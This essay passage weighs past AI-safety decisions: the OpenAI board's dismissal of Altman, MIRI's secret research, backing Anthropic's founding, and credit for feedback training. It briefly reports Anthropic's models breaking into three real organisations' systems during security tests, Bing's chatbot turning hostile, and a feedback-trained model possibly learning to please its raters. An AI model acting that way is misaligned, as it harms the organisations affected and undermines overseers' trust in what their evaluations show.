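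The board's defeat was only partial. Altman had wanted every director who supported his removal to resign, but D'Angelo stayed, and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), Scott Alexander suggested that without the dismissal Altman might have taken control of the board and abandoned its non-profit mission. He called the episode a "big PR defeat" and an "ambiguous business victory". He found the pessimistic reading more convincing, in which AI companies had become hostile to people worried about safety and nothing else had changed.

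Later opinion has been more pessimistic. A September 2024 copy of the Manifold market *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk* gives a 20% chance of yes. The market was about the consequences of the dismissal, so this figure is almost no evidence of whether the directors chose well.

WilmerHale's summary contains no finding on whether OpenAI should have rehired Altman. The committee and the new board endorsed the rehiring after seeing the firm's findings. Critics can fairly say that the old directors returned power to someone they had judged untrustworthy without making him agree to the publication of their evidence. By then the directors had little bargaining power left, mostly because of how they had handled the previous four days.

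Given what the directors knew at each point, the evidence favours the view that they had good reason to remove Altman, though much of it is still unpublished. It counts heavily against how they removed him, and it moderately supports his reinstatement. The grid gives the best case for each view.

| Question | Condemning the decision | Defending it | Too early to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there cause to remove Altman? | A reprimand and new reporting rules could have dealt with his conduct, and WilmerHale found that it did not require removal. | He misled directors about safety approvals and about each other, and a board can't supervise a chief executive whose word it can't trust. | Sutskever's file and WilmerHale's evidence are unpublished, and some executives have tried to withdraw their complaints. |
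| Was the method sound? | The directors had weeks to prepare and expected a fight, but gave the staff no reason to side with them. | They had a fragile majority, and any warning could have cost them a vote or exposed a source. | Confidential legal advice may explain their silence. |
| Was it right to reinstate him? | It returned power to someone the directors had judged untrustworthy, with their evidence still secret. | Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for a company outside the non-profit's control. | It depends on how many would really have left, which messages from that week might show. |

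## MIRI's 2018 decision to stop publishing most of its research

MIRI's research after 2018 is harder to judge than Altman's removal from OpenAI. OpenAI has kept much of the evidence about the removal private, but outsiders can see what the directors did, whereas MIRI decided in advance to keep most of its research private. On 22 November 2018, *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) pointed LessWrong readers to a long MIRI announcement, which described research directions begun the year before and a policy that most results would be "nondisclosed by default".

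### What MIRI wanted to find out

MIRI called its aim *deconfusion*, which means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Its example was infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can avoid the confusion because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts. MIRI thought AI alignment still lacked such concepts. It could give reasons why training a large system to pursue a goal might produce one that internally pursues something else, but it could not say much more without talking nonsense.

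MIRI summarised its new research directions in its review of 2018. It was looking for entirely new low-level foundations for optimisation (the search for good solutions that training an AI involves), parts of thinking that people could easily inspect, and experiments on deep alignment problems. All three directions required building software. MIRI also continued its older mathematical programme, Agent Foundations, which studies how an agent that is part of the world should reason and decide.

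### The reasons for secrecy

MIRI feared that its research would help people build more capable AI. Safety and capabilities work are so closely related that MIRI treated many insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". Checking each result before publication would not remove the risk, because it is hard to predict what other researchers will derive from an idea five or ten years later.

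MIRI also worried that this caution limited its own researchers' thinking. Those who expected to publish shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, and MIRI suspected that these ideas might include most of the deep insights it was looking for. When it set up closed retreats and rooms, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. This is evidence of how they felt, but it doesn't show that they produced better results.

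MIRI added that early scientific work has often come from isolated people, who don't have to keep translating their ideas into their colleagues' language. It now told its researchers to treat explaining their work as secondary. In response to the concern that this would harm the wider field, MIRI said that most research motivated by AI safety was already trying to attract or persuade people, and that its own strength was working directly on the central problems.

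One of MIRI's own examples counts against secrecy. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetic effects that he could not describe mathematically. James Clerk Maxwell later read the notes and worked out the mathematics, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept them private. MIRI's best reply is that secrecy "by default" does not mean forever, and that a half-formed idea may need years of private work before anyone else can use it.

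### What readers said at the time

Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, wrote the fullest response in the comments under Bensinger's post. He found the policy "quite sensible" for protecting researchers' concentration, but "a very bad strategy" for outreach and field-building. Since MIRI had openly prioritized research progress over both for at least the next few years, he thought the decisions made sense overall. This is a careful *ex ante* judgment because it compares the policy with MIRI's stated aims and acknowledges its drawbacks.

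David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public because this could give attackers ideas. He agreed that separating what one thinks about from what one can say has a real drawback.

Other readers described drawbacks for people outside MIRI. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers learn the field, and find out whether they are suited to it, by reading MIRI's work. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes on topics it was confident were safe. A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout feared spending his dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew, though he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. John Maxwell wanted several safety teams, with their best ideas merged, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. He cited NASA's practice of having three teams write the same software independently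 and letting the majority decide.

Maxwell also gave MIRI an example of the feedback it would lose by publishing less. He argued that MIRI used "optimization" to mean both finding the best value of a mathematical function and an agent reshaping its surroundings to suit its preferences, and that mixing the two caused needless confusion. He may have been wrong, but MIRI was trying to become less confused, so it had particular reason to want such criticism.

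Charlie Steiner doubted the research direction. He wrote that any system that can recognise a cat has to be complicated, so he was sceptical that replacing neural networks with another kind of model would avoid the complexity. He specified how the research could fail, which makes his objection useful under the tests for old objections. But outsiders can't tell whether the research failed for that reason, because MIRI never published it in enough detail. All these comments came after MIRI had chosen its policy, so they bear mainly on its decision to keep the policy.

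### How MIRI described the results

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations research, predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area that year. He later scored the published work against his predictions on a scale where 1 means limited progress, 2 means weak-to-modest, and 3 means modest.

| Area | Predicted | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| World-models for agents that are part of the world | 3 | 1 |
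| Delegating safely to other or future agents | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping a system's parts aligned with the whole | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

These scores do not show that the research as a whole went badly, and MIRI warned against reading them that way, because a larger share of the work than Garrabrant expected had stayed private. MIRI then decided not to make predictions for 2019, since it could not foresee what it would disclose. Secrecy therefore led it to give up one of the best protections against hindsight bias, dated predictions that are later scored.

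MIRI reported that its 2018 progress on the new research directions had been "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, though much slower than it wanted. In December 2020, MIRI quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that they had "at this point, largely failed". He said neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep focusing their main efforts there, and that MIRI was regrouping and looking for another plan. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI ranked policy and public communication ahead of research.

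Outsiders should therefore have learned little from the cheerful report. Suppose that research groups heading for success write such a report 90% of the time, and groups heading for failure 70% of the time. An outsider who had put the chance of success at 20% should then raise it to only 24% after reading the report. The admission of failure is much stronger evidence, since MIRI gained nothing by inventing one.

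### What the failure shows about each choice

MIRI's choice of research direction was separate from its choice to keep the results private, since it could have pursued the same ideas in public or kept different ideas secret. Soares's statement about the programme's failure concerned only the direction. It is also weak evidence that the direction was a bad choice, because any research programme can fail even if it was reasonable to try.

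The failure is even weaker evidence about the effect of secrecy. Suppose research like this fails 90% of the time when it is public, and that secrecy either makes no difference or raises the failure rate to 95% by cutting off feedback. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the failure should afterwards think it 51% likely that secrecy did harm.

MIRI also adopted secrecy mainly to limit the damage that a successful insight might do. Let q be the chance that publishing would give capabilities researchers something important, H the harm if it did, and c the cost of lost feedback and lost recruits. Secrecy was worth choosing if

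q × H > c

Suppose, for illustration, that the research had a 5% chance (q) of producing something dangerous, that publishing it would have done 200 units of harm (H), and that not publishing lost 6 units of benefit (c). The policy's expected value was then 0.05 × 200 − 6 = 4. If the research produced nothing dangerous, the policy would look like a waste of 6 units, as fire insurance does in a year without a fire. But a method that failed to make AI safer might still have helped someone make it more capable, so MIRI's failure does not show that its research contained nothing dangerous.

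Critics of the policy have to argue that q was small or c was large in November 2018. They have a fair case for both. MIRI was seeking an alternative to the large laboratories' methods, so those laboratories might have ignored its results for years. MIRI also described itself as confused, so it stood to benefit from criticism.

The best defence of the decision is that useful theories spread unpredictably. Readers made this point in 2026 in reply to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, a series of LessWrong posts about the past decade of alignment research. Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, now works on agent foundations and recommends it as the one kind of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. One reader replied that scientific insights apply more widely than engineering, so they are more likely to speed up capabilities. Another cited expected utility theory, the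 mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. It arguably made "reward" a meaningful concept and so helped reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. Ngo conceded that his reasons for thinking theory favours safety were still intuitions. These replies support what MIRI feared in 2018, though they don't show that its particular results were dangerous.

### Judging work that nobody can see

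MIRI had committed to not publishing most of its work whether it went well or badly, so outsiders could infer almost nothing about its progress from its silence. By contrast, a laboratory that usually publishes and then stops probably has few results to report.

Donors had to decide whether to fund MIRI without seeing most of its new research. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017, and the number of new donors fell by 27%. The total included $1.25 million in general support from Open Philanthropy. The announcement probably caused little of the decline, since it came less than six weeks before the end of the year and cryptocurrency gifts had swelled the 2017 total. Two years later, MIRI said its funding was good and it would not hold a winter fundraiser, so secrecy had not driven its supporters away.

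Those donors could examine MIRI's published mathematics, its reasons for secrecy and the record of its staff, so a reviewer should judge their gifts on the same material. Giving money to people one trusts can be reasonable, but a donor who did so in 2018 could not claim to have assessed the new research, and can't now say they should have foreseen its failure.

MIRI could have reduced the problem without publishing dangerous ideas. It could have let a few outsiders read the work in confidence and report only whether it was progressing, or given sealed predictions to someone it trusted, to be opened later. Either option would have slightly increased the risk of a leak.

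Some of the missing evidence may still exist:

- Budgets would show how much the failed directions cost. MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, against a budget of $2.1 million for 2017, but about $300,000 went on securing and fitting out a new office and about $170,000 on internships. A breakdown by research programme through 2020 would give a much better figure.
- Staff records would show whether people stayed. MIRI wanted ten new research staff by the end of 2019, had added three when it reviewed 2018, and then expected six to eight. If people left because they could not discuss or publish their work, that would count as a cost of the policy. If they left because the ideas were not working, it would not.
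- Researchers could compare their private notes with later public criticism. A commenter's remark that would have exposed a dead end in 2018 would help to measure the lost feedback. For comparison, MIRI's public paper on systems that learn goals of their own, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had five authors, three of them outside collaborators.
- Someone could compare the withheld results with what other people have published since. If the same ideas are now public, MIRI could release its versions at little risk. If experts who read them in confidence still thought some of them dangerous, that would be strong support for the policy.

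An idea that is harmless in 2026 because it is widely known may have been dangerous in 2018, when few people knew it. In the comparison with later publications, the expert readers would therefore have to judge what a capabilities researcher could have done with each idea at the time.

### Did the plan fail gracefully?

People who compare MIRI with Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI often say that MIRI at least did no harm. Ngo made a version of this argument in the comments on the first post of his retrospective, after Wei Dai, an early contributor to LessWrong, objected that Ngo was too kind to MIRI. Dai said that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might include only one philosopher, and that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for that attempt.

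Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had such a plan in 2016. In any case, he argued, its plan was the kind that "failed gracefully". MIRI meant to solve the theory of agents before building anything, whereas the laboratories put money and computing power into systems they did not understand. If MIRI had solved the theory, he thought, it would have understood its strategic position much better before taking the dangerous step. Another commenter wrote that MIRI's attempt had not made the world's situation significantly worse but that, according to writers the commenter admired, the funding of OpenAI had.

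Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan in about 2013 and, as far as he could recall or find, had not clearly retracted it until much later. Some time after 2016, a former MIRI researcher had also told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards human-level AI. Dai added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that would carry out a "pivotal act", a single drastic step meant to make the world safe from other AI. When he then asked Ngo to suppose that MIRI had solved the theory, Ngo replied that a solution could change how people think about agents as deeply as expected utility theory changed how they think about decisions.

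The evidence about MIRI's intentions is mixed. *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo's series, quotes Yudkowsky as saying in 2017 that getting an aligned AI built first "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares". But a commenter cited an interview in which Yudkowsky said he had done his "crying in 2015", which the commenter took to mean that he already thought the situation hopeless. The 2017 remark is better evidence because he made it at the time.

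An *ex ante* judgment of a plan should count the losses if it fails, because people can estimate them before they know the result. A plan with a 5% chance of gaining 100 and a 95% chance of losing 2 has an expected value of 5 − 1.9 = 3.1. If failure lost 10 instead, the same plan would be worth −4.5. Ngo is right that counting these losses favours theoretical research over paying for a laboratory, if the laboratory's failures do much more damage.

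But Dai's question about success matters as much. If a solved theory had led a small team to build a superintelligence, and that attempt was as likely to lose 300 as to gain 100, success would be worth −100 on average. The plan as a whole would then be worth −5 − 1.9 = −6.9, even if failure did little harm. Ngo's argument depends on MIRI becoming much wiser along the way, which is possible but which nobody has tested. Dai's argument depends on MIRI actually building the system, and his evidence that it would have is an old plan and one person's account.

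MIRI as an organisation also affected the race in ways that its theoretical research did not. Ngo himself reports that Yudkowsky introduced Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, to its founders at an event that MIRI co-hosted. So the claim that MIRI failed gracefully is easier to defend for its research than for everything it did.

Secrecy limited the harm from the failure by keeping any dangerous ideas from spreading, but it also left other researchers without a public record of what did not work. TurnTrout's successors could therefore spend years on an approach that MIRI had already abandoned.

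## Supporting the founding of Anthropic while the outcome is still open

MIRI admitted that its secret research had failed, so reviewers know the outcome. Anthropic is still growing, and nobody yet knows whether it will ultimately make advanced AI safer or more dangerous. People judge its founding anyway, and their judgments tend to change with the latest news.

### Who backed the company, and why

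In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and raised $124 million for a new company, Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz also invested, on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, who had family ties to the founders. About a year later FTX invested $500 million for shares without voting rights. The AI safety community also endorsed the company, and some members went to work there. Respected members encouraged engineers to apply, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, was still listing Anthropic's safety-related jobs in 2025.

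Anthropic set out its reasoning most fully in March 2023. It argued that many serious problems might appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety methods, such as having AI models debate each other in front of a human judge, work only on large models. Safety researchers therefore needed an institution that could build large models and would put safety first. Anthropic accepted that this work might speed up dangerous technology. According to an early account of the plan, the company should stay reasonably close to the state of the art without racing ahead or building much bigger models than its rivals.

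The founders were also in a hurry. One of them told the journalist Karen Hao that the scaling laws had put them "on a clock", because the cost of training a leading model would keep rising.

### What a careful investor could have seen

Some reasons for doubt were public before anyone invested. Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, but then became director and later vice-president of research, and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of Anthropic's seven founders had co-written the 2020 paper on scaling laws. This shows that investors were backing people who were unusually good at making AI more capable, though it doesn't show bad faith.

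OpenAI's history was also a warning. By 2021 OpenAI had a profit-making arm and investment from Microsoft, so commercial pressure was easier to foresee for Anthropic than it had been for OpenAI in 2017.

At least one person, Wei Dai, turned down the chance to invest. He later wrote that he had not wanted to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk of extinction, or gain a financial reason to think well of the company. Tallinn says that the question of approval made him hesitate too, and that he discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI at around that time. Both men gave their reasons from memory, but Dai is less likely to misremember refusing to invest than Tallinn is to misremember a private doubt.

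Few people argued in public about whether to support Anthropic's founding. In *What just happened?*, Ngo lists only a handful of discussions before ChatGPT about whether the community should criticise AI companies. He admits strongly downvoting one of them for fear of alienating OpenAI. As with the OpenAI grant, the lack of public objections to Anthropic in 2021 therefore shows very little.

Criticism grew in 2023. In April, a leaked investor pitch described a plan to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied developing stronger models to stronger safeguards. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the name assumed scaling could be done responsibly.

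### A promise that nobody wrote down

Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Gwern Branwen, who writes about scaling, came away from a long talk with Amodei in October 2022 believing that Anthropic would train powerful models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for a rival to move first. A critic of the company reports that Nishad Singh, an FTX executive, had the same impression. Some Anthropic employees have since said that holding back was a priority at the time but never a commitment.

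In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. In late September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index of model intelligence.

If Amodei made a promise, breaking it counts against him. But the investors also made a mistake, whatever he told them. Anyone who invested partly because they expected Anthropic not to race could easily have asked for that commitment in writing. Unless an unpublished agreement contains such a clause, they relied on an impression, which would have been careless even if Anthropic had stayed in second place.

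An employee who joined in 2021 was more careful. Before starting, the employee wrote down conditions for leaving, and added others as the company adopted new policies. The conditions included a severe or wilful breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy and misleading the public about it. Outsiders can't check the full list because the employee has published only a sample, but the written list should make it harder for the employee's standards to slip unnoticed.

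### Verdicts that follow the news

| Date | News | Whose case it seems to help | Bearing on the 2021 decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic trains its first Claude model and does not release it | Supporters | Some evidence that the founders meant what they had told investors |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus advances the frontier | Critics | Depends on what Amodei had promised |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Critics | Some evidence, since competitive pressure was foreseeable |
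| August 2026 | Annual revenue reportedly passes $65 billion | Both | Almost none |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower development | Supporters | A little evidence about the founders' motives |

Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Critics can cite this figure as proof of a race between AI companies, and supporters can cite it as proof of Anthropic's influence. An investor in 2021 could not have known it, and the company might have grown as fast under reckless founders as under careful ones.

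Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had changed its commitments before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety standards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without publishing a definition of the fourth, and said that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise.

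In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. At the end of August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

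Someone who judged the founding by the news in January, March and late September 2026 could easily have reached three verdicts on one decision made in 2021. The evidence justifies much smaller changes, as an example with invented figures shows. A reviewer starts out 70% confident that the founders sincerely put safety first. If sincere founders under heavy competition would drop such a pledge 60% of the time, and insincere ones 90%, then learning that it was dropped should lower the reviewer's confidence to 61%. Insincere founders might also call for a slowdown, since a leading company can gain from rules that hold back its rivals. If they would do so 25% of the time, and sincere founders 50%, then learning of such a call should raise the reviewer's confidence to 76%. Two pieces of dramatic news can therefore nearly cancel out.

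People also give the founders' sincerity too much weight. Founders who truly feared AI could still have started a race, and investors had to consider that.

### The argument that the founding sped up a race

A critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" and admits that the essay is deliberately one-sided. The essay begins with the founders' time at OpenAI, where they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published their methods. GPT-3 led researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to ask for bigger models, though their executives mostly held back until ChatGPT came out. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

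The same people then founded Anthropic as a rival. In July 2023 it offered a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it was the first to release a model that could operate a computer's browser. It also came to depend on Amazon, which invested $8 billion.

The critic sees a pattern that has now occurred three times. People worried about AI supported DeepMind, then lost trust in it and supported OpenAI, then lost trust in OpenAI and supported Anthropic. Each laboratory attracted safety-minded staff and early funding, and each ended up needing a large technology company. The first two cases are a useful base rate because both had followed this pattern by 2021, when Anthropic was founded. Two cases are too few to give a probability, but they should have worried any investor who expected Anthropic to stay independent.

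The rest of the argument is a weaker case against the founding than it looks. The work on GPT-3 came before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic's backers did not cause it, though they should have taken it into account. ChatGPT set off the race in November 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. The critic also concedes that the releases of 2023 and 2024 did not greatly advance the state of the art, and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI. Another well-funded competitor probably did speed up the race from 2023 onwards, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

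*What just happened?* also criticizes the research itself. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. According to Ngo, the company was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. He also thinks Amodei ignores how much his own racing at OpenAI created the problem Anthropic now claims to be solving.

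Ngo gives Anthropic some credit too, for holding Claude back before ChatGPT and for its early work on understanding what happens inside neural networks. After seeing more evidence, he withdrew one accusation, that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back the scaling-laws paper. But his list of four continuing mistakes, quoted in *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, still includes trusting Anthropic too much, as people once trusted OpenAI.

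### Whether the community mainly sped up AI

Ngo argues that the AI safety community as a whole set out to advance safety faster than capabilities and did the opposite. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed it as a first step towards supervising stronger systems, and it helped to turn raw language models into usable chatbots.

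Researchers who cared about alignment also joined WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet, partly because they expected browsing to make it more honest. A member of the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, whose leaders had doubted that language alone could lead to general intelligence, the push for large language models came from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had arrived from OpenAI.

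Paul Christiano, who helped invent the feedback method, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversation. Ngo disagrees, citing a test in which OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with feedback to a version of GPT-3 with over 100 times as many parameters. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, objects that the small model may have learned to please those particular raters.

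Readers of Ngo's series asked what he was comparing the record with. Safety may have been much harder to advance, in which case even a good strategy would have advanced capabilities more than safety. Ngo says he can't reason reliably about effects on the whole world, and he doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for it. He is confident only that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power.

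He is most persuasive when he argues against the excuse that somebody else would have done it. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the "somebody else" was often another safety researcher with the same excuse. If any one of three laboratories could have brought chatbots forward by two years, each can truthfully say that its absence would have changed nothing, even though chatbots would have arrived two years later if none of the three had existed.

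The evidence therefore supports the claim that the community sped up capabilities, but it doesn't show by how much. Ngo himself rejects Karen Hao's view that large language models could have come only from OpenAI, because computing was getting cheaper for everyone.

### The argument for the founding

Tallinn argues in his defence that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that if he and Moskovitz had refused to invest, venture capitalists would have supplied as much, perhaps at a higher valuation, as they did for other companies that split off from OpenAI. The critic who wrote the 2025 essay conceded in reply that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. Tallinn has an interest in this conclusion, and evidence of what other investors offered Anthropic in 2021 would test it.

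He also believes the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If so, other investors could have replaced his money but not his patience. Friendlier investors may have made it easier to hold off on releasing Claude in 2022.

Others defend Anthropic by arguing that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work at the frontier, the models will be built by people who care less about the danger, and progress may slow only a little. One defender thinks useful safety work is most likely to come from people who work with the newest systems, and attributes most of the disagreement about Anthropic to that belief. Anthropic has also influenced its competitors. After it published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI and DeepMind published their own versions.

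Some supporters add that delay can be dangerous. If companies hold back while chips improve, the next one to try can scale up suddenly, whereas early progress is gradual and gives people time to adapt. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up investment, algorithms and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. The argument can hold for one of these inputs, but not for all of them at once.

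### What nobody knows

Judging the results of supporting Anthropic's founding requires knowing how the development of advanced AI will end and what would have happened without the company. Nobody knows either. The first may become clear with time, but nobody will ever observe the second.

A calculation shows how much turns on them. Let an investor in 2021 give Anthropic a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good, perhaps by solving a safety problem that no other company would have solved. The expected good is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Let racing cost 5 units if it matters, meaning if an extra competitor really does leave the world less time to prepare. If p is the chance that it matters, the founding is worth

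2 − 5p

This is zero when p is 40%. Below that the founding was a good bet, and above it a bad one.

| Chance of doing the good | Value if racing has a 20% chance of mattering | At 40% | At 60% | Verdict turns at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −2 | 20% |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | −1 | 40% |
| 40% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 80% |

In 2021, informed people could reasonably have held almost any position in this table. Someone who expects safety methods to come from work on the newest models belongs near the bottom, and someone who thinks the problem needs a new theory belongs near the top. News about revenue doesn't change either number much.

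The argument that other venture capital would have replaced Tallinn's money changes the calculation less than its defenders think. If there was a 90% chance of replacement, his share of the result is 0.1 × (2 − 5p). That is a tenth of the size, but it is still negative when p is above 40%. Replaceability therefore reduces the harm of a bad investment without making it a good one.

Tallinn's case therefore depends on what he does with the returns, which he says he spends on AI safety. If those gifts are worth 0.3 units whatever happens, his investment is worth

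0.1 × (2 − 5p) + 0.3

which is positive for any p below 100%. The sum leaves out anyone who joined Anthropic because he had endorsed it. It also assumes that he can sell his shares in time. Tallinn accepts that he often can't, and that his policy works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon.

### What a reviewer can grade today

The decision to support Anthropic's founding can be judged now, though it is too early to judge the results. Whether Anthropic reduces the chance of a catastrophe depends on events that have not happened, so a verdict on the results would mostly reflect the reviewer's forecast. Waiting another ten years may bring out more documents about the decision, but it will not change what Tallinn and Moskovitz knew in 2021.

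On the public record, backing Anthropic was a defensible bet. Powerful language models looked likely, OpenAI was already building them under commercial pressure, and a second team that took the danger seriously might have helped. The investors' preparation looks worse, because no public document shows that they tried to limit the risk of a race, even though both that risk and the pressure on the company to race were plain.

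| Question | What a reviewer can say now | What would improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was backing the company reasonable in 2021? | Yes, though refusing was reasonable too | Notes of the investors' talks with the founders, and rival offers of money |
| Did the investors secure the restraint they were counting on? | Apparently not | The shareholders' agreements |
| Has Anthropic kept its public commitments? | Not all of them, and it weakened the most important | Minutes showing whether its trustees objected |
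| Did it speed up AI? | Probably, by an unknown amount | Its rivals' internal plans from 2023 onwards |
| Has it made a catastrophe less likely? | Nobody can say | How AI development ends, which would still leave the counterfactual unknown |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of its directors. An employee argued in 2025 that this gives the trust real control, and that the trust receives safety reports before each major release. An outside researcher replied that the company's executives seemed to have great influence over whom the trust appointed. OpenAI's board also had formal control, but in November 2023 that was not enough to keep Sam Altman from returning after the board fired him. If the trustees' minutes show that they resisted dropping the pause pledge, that would be evidence of some independence, even though the pledge was dropped.

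## Giving early strategy credit for good outcomes

Outcome bias distorts praise as well as blame, and the AI safety community has successes to claim too. Its members helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, and today's AI systems are easier to instruct and supervise than many of them feared. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is not a reason to condemn the OpenAI grant should be equally reluctant to praise an earlier choice because something went well.

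A reviewer of a success should find out whether anyone predicted it, whether the community's work caused it, and whether companies would have built the same thing anyway.

### Partial credit

Suppose a good outcome had an 80% chance of happening without a piece of work and a 90% chance with it. The work then raised the probability by 10 percentage points. If the outcome is worth 100 units, the work was worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, and it was a good bet if the resources it used were worth less than that. People who see only the good outcome tend to credit the work with all 100 units.

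| Chance of success without the work | Chance with it | Credit | Chance that a success depended on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10 points | 11% |
| 20% | 90% | 70 points | 78% |
| 90% | 80% | −10 points | None |

The last column assumes that the work only ever helps or only ever harms. In the top row, 10 of every 90 successes (11%) would not have happened without the work. In the bottom row the work is harmful, but success still follows it 80% of the time, so most people who do such work can point to a good result afterwards.

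A reviewer should judge a decision by the probabilities a careful person could have assigned beforehand. A funder who had good reason to expect a gain of 10 points chose well even if the actual gain was 2.

### Training from human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that later helped make chatbots usable. People compared pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour, and a second model learned to predict which clip they would prefer. The researchers then trained the system to earn high scores from that model.

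Christiano deserves some credit for foresight. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He pursued the method anyway, and it proved practical. But he wanted it mainly as a base for more ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, rather than as a way to make a popular chatbot. He expected those methods to start working with models the size of a small version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

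The community's work clearly caused this success, since safety researchers at OpenAI developed the method and adapted it to language. It is harder to say whether companies would have achieved it without them. Christiano thinks somebody was bound to do it eventually. A critic replied that when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own version, and its staff had largely come from OpenAI. The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which alarmed users with its hostility in early 2023 and which, according to one informed guess, Microsoft had trained without the method. Another reader thought Microsoft had used poor training data, so the example is inconclusive.

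One reader argued to Christiano that his work on feedback training either made no difference, because others would have done it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but both have to be adjusted for what others would have done. He guesses, wildly by his own account, that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, partly because others would have done much of it. In that case, he can't claim the whole benefit of feedback training either.

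He thinks the benefit was larger than the harm because his team worked on the method before it had much commercial value. Safety researchers could therefore start early on the next problem, while products benefited only later, when companies had their own reasons to build the method. The objection he finds most compelling is that the next methods mostly didn't work on GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for others to develop feedback training and spent the time on something else. On this evidence, the decision to develop the method was reasonable, and its developers deserve modest credit for how usable chatbots became.

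### Language models that follow plain instructions

Early writing on AI safety often featured machines that obeyed people too literally. In one essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building without saying you wanted her alive and well. Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

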